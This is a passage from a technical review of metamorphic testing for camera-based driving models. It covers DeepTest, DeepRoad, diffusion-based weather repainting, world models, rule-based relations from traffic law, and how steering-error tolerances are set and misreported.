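Zhang and colleagues tested the validator on 600 real photographs each of sunny, rainy and snowy driving. With a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. A car that rejected one in five sunny frames would be impractical unless it ignored isolated rejections. When the team skipped VGGNet and applied PCA to the images directly, the rainy and snowy images no longer separated from the training images.

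These rates probably overstate how well the validator works. The sunny images came from the same Udacity project as the training images, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube, so the validator may partly have detected a different camera or kind of road. The experiment included no sunny YouTube videos as a control. DeepRoad also applied PCA to the new and training images together. When half the data is snow and half is sun, the difference between them is likely to be one of the main directions that PCA finds. A validator in a car would have to judge the current image without first collecting hundreds of others from the same snowstorm.

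### Should a model trained in the sun drive in snow at all?

DeepRoad's two tools make conflicting assumptions about snow. The metamorphic test counts a violation if a steering model trained on sunny drives changes its angle too much in snow. The validator treats the same snow as an invalid input, on which the model should not steer at all. Zhang and colleagues justify the validator with a result from learning theory, that a model's accuracy is guaranteed only for inputs from the distribution it was trained on. By that standard, nobody should expect these models to steer correctly in snow, and a violation adds little to what was already clear from the training data.

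The conflict disappears if the tester treats the steering model and the validator as one system, so that a violation matters only if the validator accepts the snowy image. Zhang and colleagues did not run their generated images through the validator, so it's unknown how many violations would remain. Doing so would also have measured how realistic the images were, since convincing snow should be close to real snow in the validator's three-dimensional space.

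Whether a car must be able to drive in snow depends on its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers say it is designed to work. A car with an attentive driver can hand over control when snow begins, but a driverless taxi must either handle the snow or stay off the road. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions the company's driverless cars could already handle, and describes work to extend this to snowier winters. For a company in that position, a snow test measures how much work remains before it can start service in a new city, and a violation is not yet a defect in the service it already offers.

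### Diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, usually guided by a written description. If it starts from a partly noised photograph instead, it produces an altered version of that photograph. Developers have already trained these models on huge image collections, so a tester can ask for autumn or a dust storm without collecting videos of either.

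Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, put such a generator inside a driving simulator. The simulator computes the car's movement and draws the camera image, the generator repaints the image, and the driving model steers using the repainted version. The model's commands go back to the simulator, which makes the test closed-loop.

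One study compared three ways of repainting simulator images. Instruction editing changes the entire image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road from the original and repaints everything else, using the simulator's exact record of which pixels are road. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then adds some noise to the result and repaints the whole image, guided by the outlines in the original, so that the old and new parts blend better.

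The greatest risk is that the generator also changes the road, for example by widening it or adding an intersection. Baresi and colleagues check for this with a second network that marks the road pixels in both images. They score the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and discard the new image if the score is below 0.9. They chose this cutoff after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

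To test the check, they showed people 108 pairs of original and repainted images and asked whether the road was the same. The check had accepted half of these pairs and rejected the other half. At least two thirds of the participants agreed with each other on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of all 87 pairs and wrongly rejected 18%. Wrong acceptances rise to 13% (3 of 23) when counted only among the roads people judged changed, and wrong rejections rise to 25% (16 of 64) among those judged unchanged. About 6% of the images the check accepted had a changed road. Wrong rejections only waste time, because the tester can generate another image, but wrong acceptances can produce false positives, so it makes sense to set the cutoff high.

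The three methods differed widely in how often they changed the road and how many failures they exposed. Failures are collisions and lane departures, totaled across four driving models and nine conditions.

| Method | Images rejected | Time per image | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 0.9 s | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 1.2 s | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 2.2 s | 92 |

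Instruction editing accounts for more than two thirds of the 600 failures, but people rated its images as the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues accept that unrealistic images may mislead the driving models even when the road has the right shape, so checking the shape cannot rule this out. They also found that these images were further from the training data, so the tests may have been harder. The DeepRoad team had likewise criticized DeepTest's images as unrealistic.

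Inpainting has the opposite weakness, because it copies the road exactly and changes only the scenery around it. This is a fair test of whether scenery distracts the driving model, but it leaves out much of what makes bad weather difficult, such as glare on wet asphalt or lane lines under snow. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain from their conditions because a slippery road may call for different steering.

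Diffusion models are also slow, and they can render consecutive frames quite differently. Baresi and colleagues addressed both problems by training a CycleGAN to imitate the diffusion model, with a separate network for each condition and method. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and makes a test run only 2% longer. It is closely related to the network in DeepRoad, but it learns from images generated by the diffusion model instead of images from YouTube.

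They also tried the method on InterFuser, a more capable driving system that uses three cameras and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light. In a simulated city, the repainted images led to 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions that did not occur with the original images. For this test they extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, since a missing traffic light would make the comparison meaningless. They repainted only the camera images, so the LiDAR data still showed the original scene.

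### Snow as a warning of crashes

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a diffusion model to study whether violations can predict a crash. They built a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings, in the Udacity simulator and tested a version of DAVE-2. They used Stable Diffusion XL to alter each camera image by changing the background, adding snow or narrowing the lane. In each case the steering should stay about the same. They had outlined the approach earlier that year in *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, but there they reversed the direction of the lane instead of narrowing it, and the steering was supposed to reverse too.

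Snow gave the best results, flagging 141 of 196 crashes (72%), compared with 44 (22%) for DeepRoad. It also raised more false alarms, in 15% of the harmless cases compared with 6%. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique nevertheless report that its precision, the share of alarms that preceded a real crash, was much higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.15.

Most of that gap in precision comes from the test data. The team's snow test included 480 harmless cases, while the DeepRoad test included 3,901, which gave DeepRoad many more chances to raise a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 15%, the snow test would have produced about 585 false alarms on 3,901 harmless cases, for a precision of about 0.19. The newer method catches far more crashes, but its alarms are only slightly more reliable than DeepRoad's. The team doesn't report how often Stable Diffusion XL preserved the shape of the road. They kept the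 edits weak, which should help, but probably also limits how much snow appears.

### Checks on edited video

Generated video must also stay consistent from frame to frame. To achieve this, *AutoMT* edits a single image and passes it to VISTA, a video generator trained on driving footage, which produces the frames that follow. InstructPix2Pix, the instruction-based editor that Baresi and colleagues also used, changes the weather, and another diffusion model adds objects such as pedestrians.

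The framework's automatic checks accepted 41% of the resulting tests for German roads and 48% for Californian ones. In most of the rejected cases, the requested change did not show up properly in the image. A language model that can read images also checks whether the type of road is still the same, and about 98% of the tests passed this check. This requirement is much weaker than the one Baresi and colleagues set, because an image can still pass if the highway now bends left.

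Fifteen licensed drivers rated the realism of 118 of the accepted tests at an average of 3.6 out of 5. In one test, the editor had removed trees to make room for pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues had worried in 2018 that DeepRoad's generator might make similar changes. In another test, the video was blurry and unnaturally smooth.

### World models

A world model continuously generates a car's surroundings and responds to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can start from a recorded drive and use a written prompt to change the time of day or make the weather cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy or sunny. They can also send the car along a different route. The model produces camera images and LiDAR data together, so both sensors can show the new scene, unlike in the InterFuser test. It can also convert ordinary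 dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

This would allow a much stronger version of DeepRoad's test, in which a complete driving system repeats the same drive in sun and in snow and the tester compares the two paths. Waymo does not describe making this comparison. Its announcement includes examples, such as a snow-covered tropical street, but no figures on how often changing the weather also changes the road or the traffic.

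Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 against testing with simulators of this kind. A generated world has no physics engine to enforce the laws of motion, so a collision in it may be an artifact. For that reason, they ran their own generator on top of a conventional simulator. Waymo's system is far more advanced than those they had in mind, but without published error rates outsiders can't tell how far the objection still applies. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also describes the generated worlds as material for training Waymo's cars. If engineers train and test a driving system on images from the same generator, the system may adapt to that generator's snow and perform better in tests than in real snow.

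Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the successor to the model that Waymo adapted, lets users change the weather with a prompt while the simulation runs.

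## Which changes to a scene should leave the steering alone, and which should not?

A test that expects the same steering angle in snow is unfair if the correct angle changes with the weather, even if the snow is rendered perfectly. Tian and colleagues applied the same relation, that the angle should stay the same, to all nine of DeepTest's transformations. This relation suits some of them, but under others a good driver would turn the wheel, and the test would record a violation for a model that did the same.

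### Brightness, contrast and blur

Changing an image's brightness or contrast doesn't change the shape of the road, so the steering should stay the same. This makes it about the fairest test available. Mild blur is nearly as fair, since it resembles a slightly dirty or out-of-focus lens. These tests become unfair when the change is strong enough to hide the lane, as DeepTest's highest contrast setting does.

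A brightness test can also leave the input to some models unchanged. Rambo works on the differences between three consecutive frames. If the tester adds 50 to every pixel value in every frame, the addition cancels out except where pixels reach the maximum of 255, so elsewhere Rambo's input does not change. If the tester brightens only one of the three frames, Rambo receives a flash across the whole picture, which is much harsher than a change in the light.

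### Shifts, turns and enlargements

NVIDIA's engineers used shifted images to teach DAVE-2 to change its steering when the car is off-center or points away from the direction of the road. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) explain in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that a human driver's recordings are not enough for training, because the network must also learn to recover from mistakes or the car will slowly drift off the road. They therefore added the shifted images to the training data. Cameras to the left and right of the main one supplied two of the shifts, and software produced the others by warping the nearest camera's image. For each added image, the team replaced the driver's steering command with one that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

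DAVE-2 expresses a steering command as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in meters and left turns are negative. Suppose a car is on a straight road, half a meter to the right of the lane center. To return smoothly over the next 30 meters, it must start on a leftward arc with a radius of about 300 meters, so the correct command is about $-1/300$ instead of the 0 that would be correct at the lane center.

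One of DeepTest's geometric transformations slides the whole image sideways, which has about the same effect as turning the camera. In an image 640 pixels wide, from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a slide of 50 pixels matches a turn of about 5 degrees. A car pointing 5 degrees away from its lane at 15 meters per second moves 1.3 meters sideways every second, so a driver would have to correct it at once.

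If the car moves sideways without turning, near parts of the road shift more in the picture than distant ones. For a camera $h$ meters above a flat road that moves $d$ meters to the right, a road point $v$ pixels below the horizon moves from $x$ to

$$x' = x - \frac{d}{h}\,v$$

When a car shifts sideways, the lane line beside the hood moves a long way in the camera image while the horizon stays where it is. A horizontal shear has the same effect. With a camera 1.4 meters above the road, DeepTest's shear factors of −0.1 and −1.0 match cars that are 14 centimeters and 1.4 meters too far to the right. DeepTest shears from the top edge of the picture, not the horizon, which also slides the whole view to the left, as if the car had turned right as well. The correct response is therefore to steer left. In NVIDIA's simulated tests, a car more than one meter from the lane center counted as needing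 a human to take over.

Enlarging a picture about its center makes bends look sharper. On flat ground, the scene looks compressed lengthwise by the scaling factor $k$ but keeps its width, so a bend of radius $R$ looks roughly like one of radius $R/k^2$. At DeepTest's smallest factor, 1.5, a bend with a radius of 180 meters looks like one of 80 meters, so a model that steers more sharply is responding correctly to the enlarged picture.

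"Rotation" can refer to two movements. Bojarski and colleagues rotated the car's heading, as if it were pointing toward the curb. DeepTest turns the picture like a photograph on a table, which resembles the view from a car leaning to one side. Uneven roads can make a car lean by 2 or 3 degrees, which should hardly affect the steering, but no car leans by 30 degrees in ordinary driving.

An invariance test gives the wrong result on shifted and sheared images, because it passes a model that keeps the same steering angle and leaves the lane, and fails one that steers back. Testers can still use these images with a different relation, such as that the model should steer farther left when the view is from farther right.

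The warping can also cause false positives. Bojarski and colleagues treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. They found that this distortion wasn't a big problem for training. It matters more in a test, because one badly distorted truck may be enough to change the steering angle for that image.

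### Mirror images

Flipping a picture from left to right should reverse the steering angle:

$$DNN(\text{mirror}(i)) = -DNN(i)$$

This equivariant relation can expose a fault that invariance tests miss. Suppose a model always steers 2 degrees too far to the left. If only the brightness changes, both outputs contain the same error, so the two angles still agree. On a bend that requires 10 degrees to the right, the model predicts 8. On the mirrored bend, which requires 10 degrees to the left, it predicts 12. The two angles should be equal and opposite, but their sizes differ by 4 degrees, which reveals the bias.

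The mirrored scene also has to be one the model should be able to handle. On a mirrored American road, traffic drives on the left and the yellow center line is to the car's right. A model trained in California may steer badly there and still drive safely in California. One-way roads and roads without markings avoid most of this problem. The camera should also sit in the middle of the car, because flipping the view from an off-center camera changes where the car appears to be in the lane.

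### Rain, snow and darkness

Rain doesn't change the course of the road, so the car should follow the same path. But rain lengthens the braking distance and reduces visibility, so the car should drive more slowly. DeepTest and DeepRoad could test only whether the car follows the same path. Darkness is similar to rain because it reduces visibility without changing the road's course.

When snow covers the lane lines, drivers may follow the tracks of earlier cars or keep away from an edge they can't see, so the steering angle from the sunny drive is no longer a reliable reference. The same is true if the road is slippery. The steering relation is most reliable for rain or light snow that leaves the road's edges and markings visible.

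### How strong may a change be?

A tester therefore needs to decide when too little of the scene remains visible. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed basing this limit on human vision. If a change does not affect what a person recognizes in a picture, it should not affect the network either.

In their first example, they added more and more random noise to a street photograph until the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), a formula that estimates whether a viewer would notice a difference, indicated a visible change. By this measure, noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, noise at that limit typically changes a pixel by about 66 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Most people would surely notice that, so the formula needed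 checking against real viewers.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, then ran experiments with about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. Between photographs they saw a noise pattern, which limited how long their visual system could keep processing the previous one. Some photographs were originals, and others had been altered by one of eight transformations at widely varying strengths. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each transformation. Five people judged each image, for a total of 80,000 answers.

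The team did not measure strength by the settings of the editing software. Brightening a dark photograph can help a viewer, while brightening a pale one by the same amount washes it out. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives, and defined the visual change between an original $x$ and its altered version $x'$ as

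$$\Delta_v(x, x') = 1 - VIF(x, x')$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the picture. At 1, no visual information from the original remains.

Next, they sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and used a statistical test to find where human performance dropped. The accuracy limit is the visual change at which people became significantly worse at spotting cars than with the originals. The consistency limit is the visual change at which people's answers for the altered and original images began to differ more often than they did after minimal changes.

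| Transformation | Accuracy limit | Consistency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86. The consistency limit is the relevant one for metamorphic tests. It is by far the strictest for contrast, where people's answers began to change long before their overall accuracy fell.

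None of the 13 image classifiers tested met these requirements with 95% confidence, though many came close. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under noise that people tolerated. The largest drop, from 99.4% to 91.3%, occurred in a network for very small images under changes in contrast.

These limits are not ready for use in steering tests. A heavily blurred car may still be recognizable as a dark block after a thin lane line has vanished. On the other hand, a driver watches a moving scene and has more than a fifth of a second to look at it. To find a limit for steering, researchers would have to show people altered road scenes and ask where the road goes. They would also have to repeat the experiment for different kinds of images, because the limits vary with the images used. With the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, the accuracy limit was 0.61 instead of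 0.84 for frost, and 0.60 instead of 0.94 for JPEG compression.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 14 transformations and 7,718 people, who chose among 16 object categories. No network matched human performance over the full range of visual change, although a few did slightly better than people at particular strengths of change. Different types of noise affected people in similar ways, so researchers may be able to measure human limits for one type and reuse them for others. The networks reacted differently to those types, so they still need to be tested on each one.

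VIF applies only to changes in pixel values. Shen and colleagues note that geometric changes would need another measure, so neither experiment shows how far a tester may shift or rotate a road image.

### Rules that require the car to respond

Many traffic rules require a driver to do something different when the scene changes. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, developed software called RMT that turns such rules into tests. The tester writes an English sentence with an "if" part, which changes the scene, and a "then" part, which states how the driving should change. Suppose the rule is that the car should slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears on the roadside. RMT handles it as follows:

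1. It matches the nouns in the "if" part to a list of things found in traffic scenes. "Pedestrian" is on the list. "Person" would also work, because its similarity score of 0.89 is above the required 0.75.
2. It matches the verb to one of three operations: add, remove or replace. "Appears" becomes "add", and "on the roadside" gives the location.
3. It turns the "then" part into a relation between the speed predicted for the seed image, $x_1$, and the speed predicted for the transformed image, $x_2$:

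$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_1} \geq 0.3$$

4. It pastes a cut-out pedestrian at the edge of the road, using a map that labels every pixel as road, sky or another class. It skips images in which something already occupies that place.
5. It runs the driving model on both images. If the model predicts 40 km/h for the seed image, it must predict 28 km/h or less for the transformed one.

Deng and colleagues wrote seven rules and tested three networks against them. Each network was trained to predict speed or steering from a single image. One used the Epoch design from the Udacity challenge, and the other two were adapted from the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet101. The seed images came from 942 test frames in A2D2, a German driving dataset. The table shows the share of tests that violated each rule.

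| Change to the scene | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the roadside | Slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| Speed limit sign on the roadside | Slow down | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian on the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian appears, then gets closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Lane lines removed | Same angle | 0% | 16% | 0% |
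| Buildings replaced with trees | Same angle | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Day becomes night | Slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |

Another table in the paper gives VGG16 a violation rate of 86% on the first rule. This appears to be a slip, because 86% would mean about 460 violations out of 532 instead of 46.

A pass on the first rule means little, because any decrease in speed is enough. A model that didn't respond to the pedestrian, and whose predictions varied randomly, would pass about half the time, and Epoch did no better. When Deng and colleagues required a decrease of at least 10%, the violation rates rose to 97%, 89% and 89%, so even the two better networks had mostly slowed by less than that. The team also acknowledges that a lower predicted speed doesn't prove that a network detected the pedestrian. Their rule with a second, closer pedestrian partly addresses this by requiring two decreases in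 a row.

The lane-line rule tests one of the difficulties of snow separately. Epoch and ResNet101 kept roughly the same steering angle without the lines, but VGG16 often changed its angle. VGG16 was also the most sensitive to rain. The team added rain with a simple filter, with the type of network DeepRoad uses, and with a newer image translator. With all three methods, VGG16 violated the steering relation in 53% to 58% of tests, while the other two networks did so in about 2% or fewer.

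### What drivers thought of the violations

Deng and colleagues also asked 64 people on Mechanical Turk to judge a sample of 345 image pairs together with VGG16's predictions. They discarded answers from people with less than a year of driving experience. The raters scored the realism of each transformed image from 1 to 7. Scores averaged about 6 for added pedestrians and signs, and 4.7 for buildings replaced with trees.

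The raters also scored how reasonable each prediction was, without knowing whether it had violated a rule. For most rules, the median score for violations was 6 out of 7, so the raters found the behavior reasonable. Violations of the night and tree rules scored lower, averaging 5 and 4. Across the whole sample, violations scored higher on average than predictions that had passed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the raters regarded the violations as likely errors, but these scores suggest the opposite.

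The sample contained too few violations to settle the question, only about 5% of the images for the pedestrian rules. A plausible reason for the high scores is that the pedestrian rule doesn't suit every image. It comes from a handbook for drivers in New South Wales, which advises slowing down for potential hazards, such as pedestrians close to the road. That advice may be sound, but drivers still pass many people on sidewalks without braking noticeably, and the team chose the 30% figure itself.

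### Rules extracted by language models

Handwritten rules cover only the situations that a tester thinks of. To find more, *AutoMT* used language models to turn 38 rules from German traffic law and 72 from Californian law into metamorphic relations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B each rewrote every rule in a fixed form, such as "Given that the car approaches an intersection, when a red light is added, then the car should slow down." GPT-4o then scored each version on whether all its parts appear in the rule, whether the rule supports it and whether its parts fit together. The version with the best score went into a database.

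A relation for school zones doesn't apply on a highway, so the software must also match relations to scenes. GPT-4o describes the time of day, weather, type of road and nearby objects in a recorded drive. The software adds the car's recorded speed and steering to this description, then retrieves a relation that fits, giving priority to those it has used least.

Three specialists in metamorphic testing checked the relations against the original rules. They agreed or strongly agreed that a relation matched its rule in 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California. Some of their objections concerned the car's current speed. One relation required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is unreasonable if it is already driving at 40 km/h. Another required it to keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong if it is standing still. The matching step is supposed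 to exclude such cases by checking the recorded speed.

The team compared AutoMT with nine handwritten relations from earlier research. AutoMT produced 46 kinds of change, including a dust storm and a collision on the road ahead. Its violation rates on six driving models ranged from 9% to 28%, and were higher than the handwritten relations' rates for every model in both places. The largest gap was for the ResNet101 model on German roads, 26% compared with 11%.

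Much of the benefit came from giving the language models a fixed vocabulary of road types, changes and responses. Without it, GPT-4o turned the traffic rules into relations too detailed for the image editor to carry out, and only 20% of the resulting Californian tests passed the automatic checks, compared with 48% when it had the vocabulary.

A higher violation rate is useful only if the violations are real. The 15 drivers who rated the realism of AutoMT's tests also judged whether the model's speed or steering was reasonable:

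| | Drivers: unreasonable | Drivers: reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

AutoMT reports a false positive rate of 14.8% and a false negative rate of 19%, both as shares of all tests. About 34% of the violations were false positives, and the relations missed about 39% of the behavior that drivers considered unreasonable. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their judgments are a rough standard.

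In one false positive, a model kept its speed after AutoMT added snow. The relation required it to slow down, but drivers thought the road looked safe enough. The weather relation can therefore be disputed for speed as well as steering, and whether it holds probably depends on how much snow there is. In one missed error, a model slowed down for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but drivers expected it to stop. The law also requires a stop, but the relation derived from it required only a lower speed.

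### Relations in simulators

Language models can also help test the simulator. In *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a customized version of ChatGPT to draft relations, which experts then refined. They used these relations to find four defects in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Such defects can affect tests of driving systems because they may look like faults in the car.

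Simulators also let testers search for combinations of scenes and changes that violate a relation. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024), Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues describe a program that keeps two populations, one of traffic scenes and one of changes such as adding a pedestrian. The program repeatedly pairs members of the two, runs the pairs in CARLA and breeds new scenes and changes from the pairs that violate a relation most severely. The researchers tested InterFuser, the camera and LiDAR system that Baresi and colleagues also used, and experts judged most of the violations they assessed to be real safety risks.

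A successor method compares two versions of the same driving system. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) retrained InterFuser on additional data and searched for cases where the old and new versions differed most in how badly they violated a relation. This can show a developer where an update has made driving worse. Each test took about two minutes, so they limited each search to about 500 simulations. They also penalized scenes that strayed too far from ones recorded in earlier runs.

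The 11 relations come from earlier research. Five expect the car to slow down, for example at night, in rain or when a pedestrian appears. The other six expect its steering to stay the same while it avoids an obstacle, and some of these are doubtful. One requires the same steering after the tester changes the car's own position, for example by moving it to another lane. DAVE-2 was trained on images based on the opposite principle, that a car in a different position may need a different steering angle. Another relation requires the same steering when the obstacle becomes larger, although a wider obstacle may call for a wider swerve. A search for the most severe violations of such a relation could favor the scenes in which the relation is wrong. Comparing two versions of the driving system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an update that correctly makes the car swerve farther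 could still look like a regression.

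## How far may the steering angle move before it counts as an error?

If the tolerance is too small, harmless wobbles count as errors, and if it is too large, a car could leave its lane without a single violation. Even in a perfectly fair test, the choice has a large effect on how many errors a study reports. When Tian and colleagues raised DeepTest's setting from 1 to 10, the violations in rain fell from 6,133 to 63. When Zhang and colleagues raised DeepRoad's from 10 to 40 degrees, one model's violations in rain fell from 656 to zero.

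### DeepTest's rule

Tian and colleagues base the tolerance on the model's own accuracy. Their reasoning is that a model already misses the driver's angle by some amount on unaltered images, so a miss of similar size on an altered image is not a new fault. They measure the usual miss by the MSE on the original images and accept a prediction on a transformed image if

$$(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i^{\tau})^2 \leq \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

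Here $\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for seed image $i$, $\hat{\theta}_i^{\tau}$ is the model's prediction after transformation $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is a number that the tester chooses. Taking square roots turns this into a tolerance for the angle itself:

$$|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i^{\tau}| \leq \sqrt{\lambda} \cdot RMSE_{orig}$$

At $\lambda = 5$, the value for which the team reports the most detailed results, the prediction may differ from the driver's angle by up to 2.24 times the model's RMSE.

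This rule compares one model output with a label, rather than comparing the model's two outputs with each other. The metamorphic part is the assumption that the seed image's label is still correct after the change. DeepTest therefore needs a recorded steering angle for every seed image, which rules out ordinary dashcam video. Any wavering in the driver's steering also affects each test.

Because DeepTest's rule uses the label, a network that always steers straight ahead fails it on the sharpest bends. A pure invariance test misses this fault.

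Unaltered images can break the rule too. Because the squared errors average to the MSE, the squared error can exceed $\lambda$ times the MSE on up to $1/\lambda$ of the images, or 20% at $\lambda = 5$. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the share would be about 2.5% at $\lambda = 5$ and 32% at $\lambda = 1$. A violation alone therefore does not show that the transformation had any effect. The tester would also have to check that the same model passed on the seed image.

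A more basic weakness is that less accurate models get a looser test. Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. If these figures are RMSEs, Epoch's steering angle can be off by twice as much as Rambo's before it counts as an error. A developer who makes a model more accurate also tightens its tolerance, so error counts from before and after an update are comparable only if the tester keeps the tolerance fixed.

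Squaring the errors makes this worse, because a few very large ones can raise the tolerance for every image. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092 and a mean absolute error of 0.055 for Chauffeur. The ratio is 1.67, whereas normally distributed errors would give 1.25, so the largest errors account for much of Chauffeur's RMSE. A percentile would be less sensitive to them. For instance, the tester could set the tolerance at the error that 95% of the original images stay below.

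### The filter on average error

Tian and colleagues recognized that the driver's angle is no longer a fair reference after, say, a rotation of 30 degrees. They therefore added a filter, which keeps a transformation at a given setting only if

$$|MSE_{(trans,\,param)} - MSE_{orig}| \leq \varepsilon$$

The first term is the model's average squared error over all images altered in that way. The team tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.03 for its detailed results.

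A large rise in average error may mean that the transformation changed the correct angle, or that it is a fair test and the model fails it badly. The filter discards the transformation in both cases, so it can remove fair tests.

Suppose the original MSE is 0.06, $\lambda$ is 5 and one unit stands for 25 degrees. Brightening the pictures makes the model miss by 15 degrees, or 0.6 units, on all 1,000 images. Each squared error is 0.36, above the limit of 0.30, so all 1,000 are violations. But the average error rises by 0.30, ten times $\varepsilon$, so the filter drops the setting and the tester reports none of them. Suppose another setting leaves the error unchanged on 980 images and makes the model miss by 25 degrees on the other 20. The average rises by only about 0.02, so the filter keeps the setting and the tester reports 20 errors, even though the first weakness is far more dangerous.

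With these values, a setting that passes the filter can have violations on at most 30% of its images, because its average squared error can be at most 0.09 and each violation has a squared error above 0.30.

The filter also makes an absence of errors hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues list no errors for Chauffeur under scaling, shear or rotation. This is expected for scaling, because Chauffeur's preprocessing almost undoes the enlargement. But the published counts don't show whether Chauffeur performed well under shear and rotation, or so badly that the filter removed the harsher settings.

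The filter does not apply to rain, fog or images from the guided search. Tian and colleagues argue that rain and fog should leave the steering angle unchanged, and that they cannot single out one transformation when the search has combined several. But unfair tests are most likely in the guided search, because its distortions accumulate, sometimes until the picture is blank.

### DeepRoad's rule

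Zhang and colleagues compare the model's two predictions directly and count a violation when

$$|DNN(i) - DNN(\tau(i))| > \epsilon$$

Their bound is a fixed angle of 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees, the same for every model. They also call it epsilon, but it is unrelated to DeepTest's filter. They give no reason for these four values when describing their method or results.

This rule doesn't use labels, so a tester can apply it to any road video. It also holds every model to the same standard, which makes comparing Autumn and Chauffeur more meaningful than under DeepTest's rule.

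If the correct steering angle is the same for both images, two predictions within 5 degrees of it can differ by at most 10 degrees. A violation, meaning a difference of more than 10 degrees, therefore proves that at least one prediction is more than 5 degrees off, even though nobody knows the correct angle. It doesn't show which one, so DeepRoad still counts a violation if the model steers wrongly in the sun and correctly in the snow.

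### Is DeepTest's tolerance 13.7 degrees or 3.2?

Tian and colleagues describe the steering angle as the angle between the car's heading and its front wheels. They put the maximum at 25 degrees to either side and divide by 25, so that predictions fall between −1 and 1. For Chauffeur they list an MSE of 0.06. With $\lambda = 5$ this gives

$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.06} = \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55, \qquad 0.55 \times 25 \approx 13.7 \text{ degrees}$$

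That is more than half of the full range to one side. But the 0.06 is probably a mislabeled RMSE, the leaderboard score of 0.058 that Ul Haq and colleagues cite. With that figure, the tolerance is

$$\sqrt{5} \times 0.058 \approx 0.13, \qquad 0.13 \times 25 \approx 3.2 \text{ degrees}$$

Confusing the two measures has the same effect as choosing a much larger $\lambda$. A limit of 0.30 is about 89 times the true MSE of 0.0034, not 5 times.

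How strict the filter is depends on the same question. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 allows the average squared error to grow by half if the MSE is 0.06, but almost tenfold if it is 0.0034, which would make the filter very weak.

The scale is also uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues treat one unit as 25 degrees too, but they took this figure from the DeepTest paper, so it is not independent support.

### What the released code settles

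The errors of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 that the DeepTest team measured are almost certainly RMSEs, based on the code that ARiSE-Lab released for DeepTest. In the scripts that measure the accuracy of Epoch and Rambo, a function named `calc_rmse` averages the squared errors and takes the square root, but each script then stores the result as `mse` and prints it with that label. The Chauffeur script calls a function of the same name.

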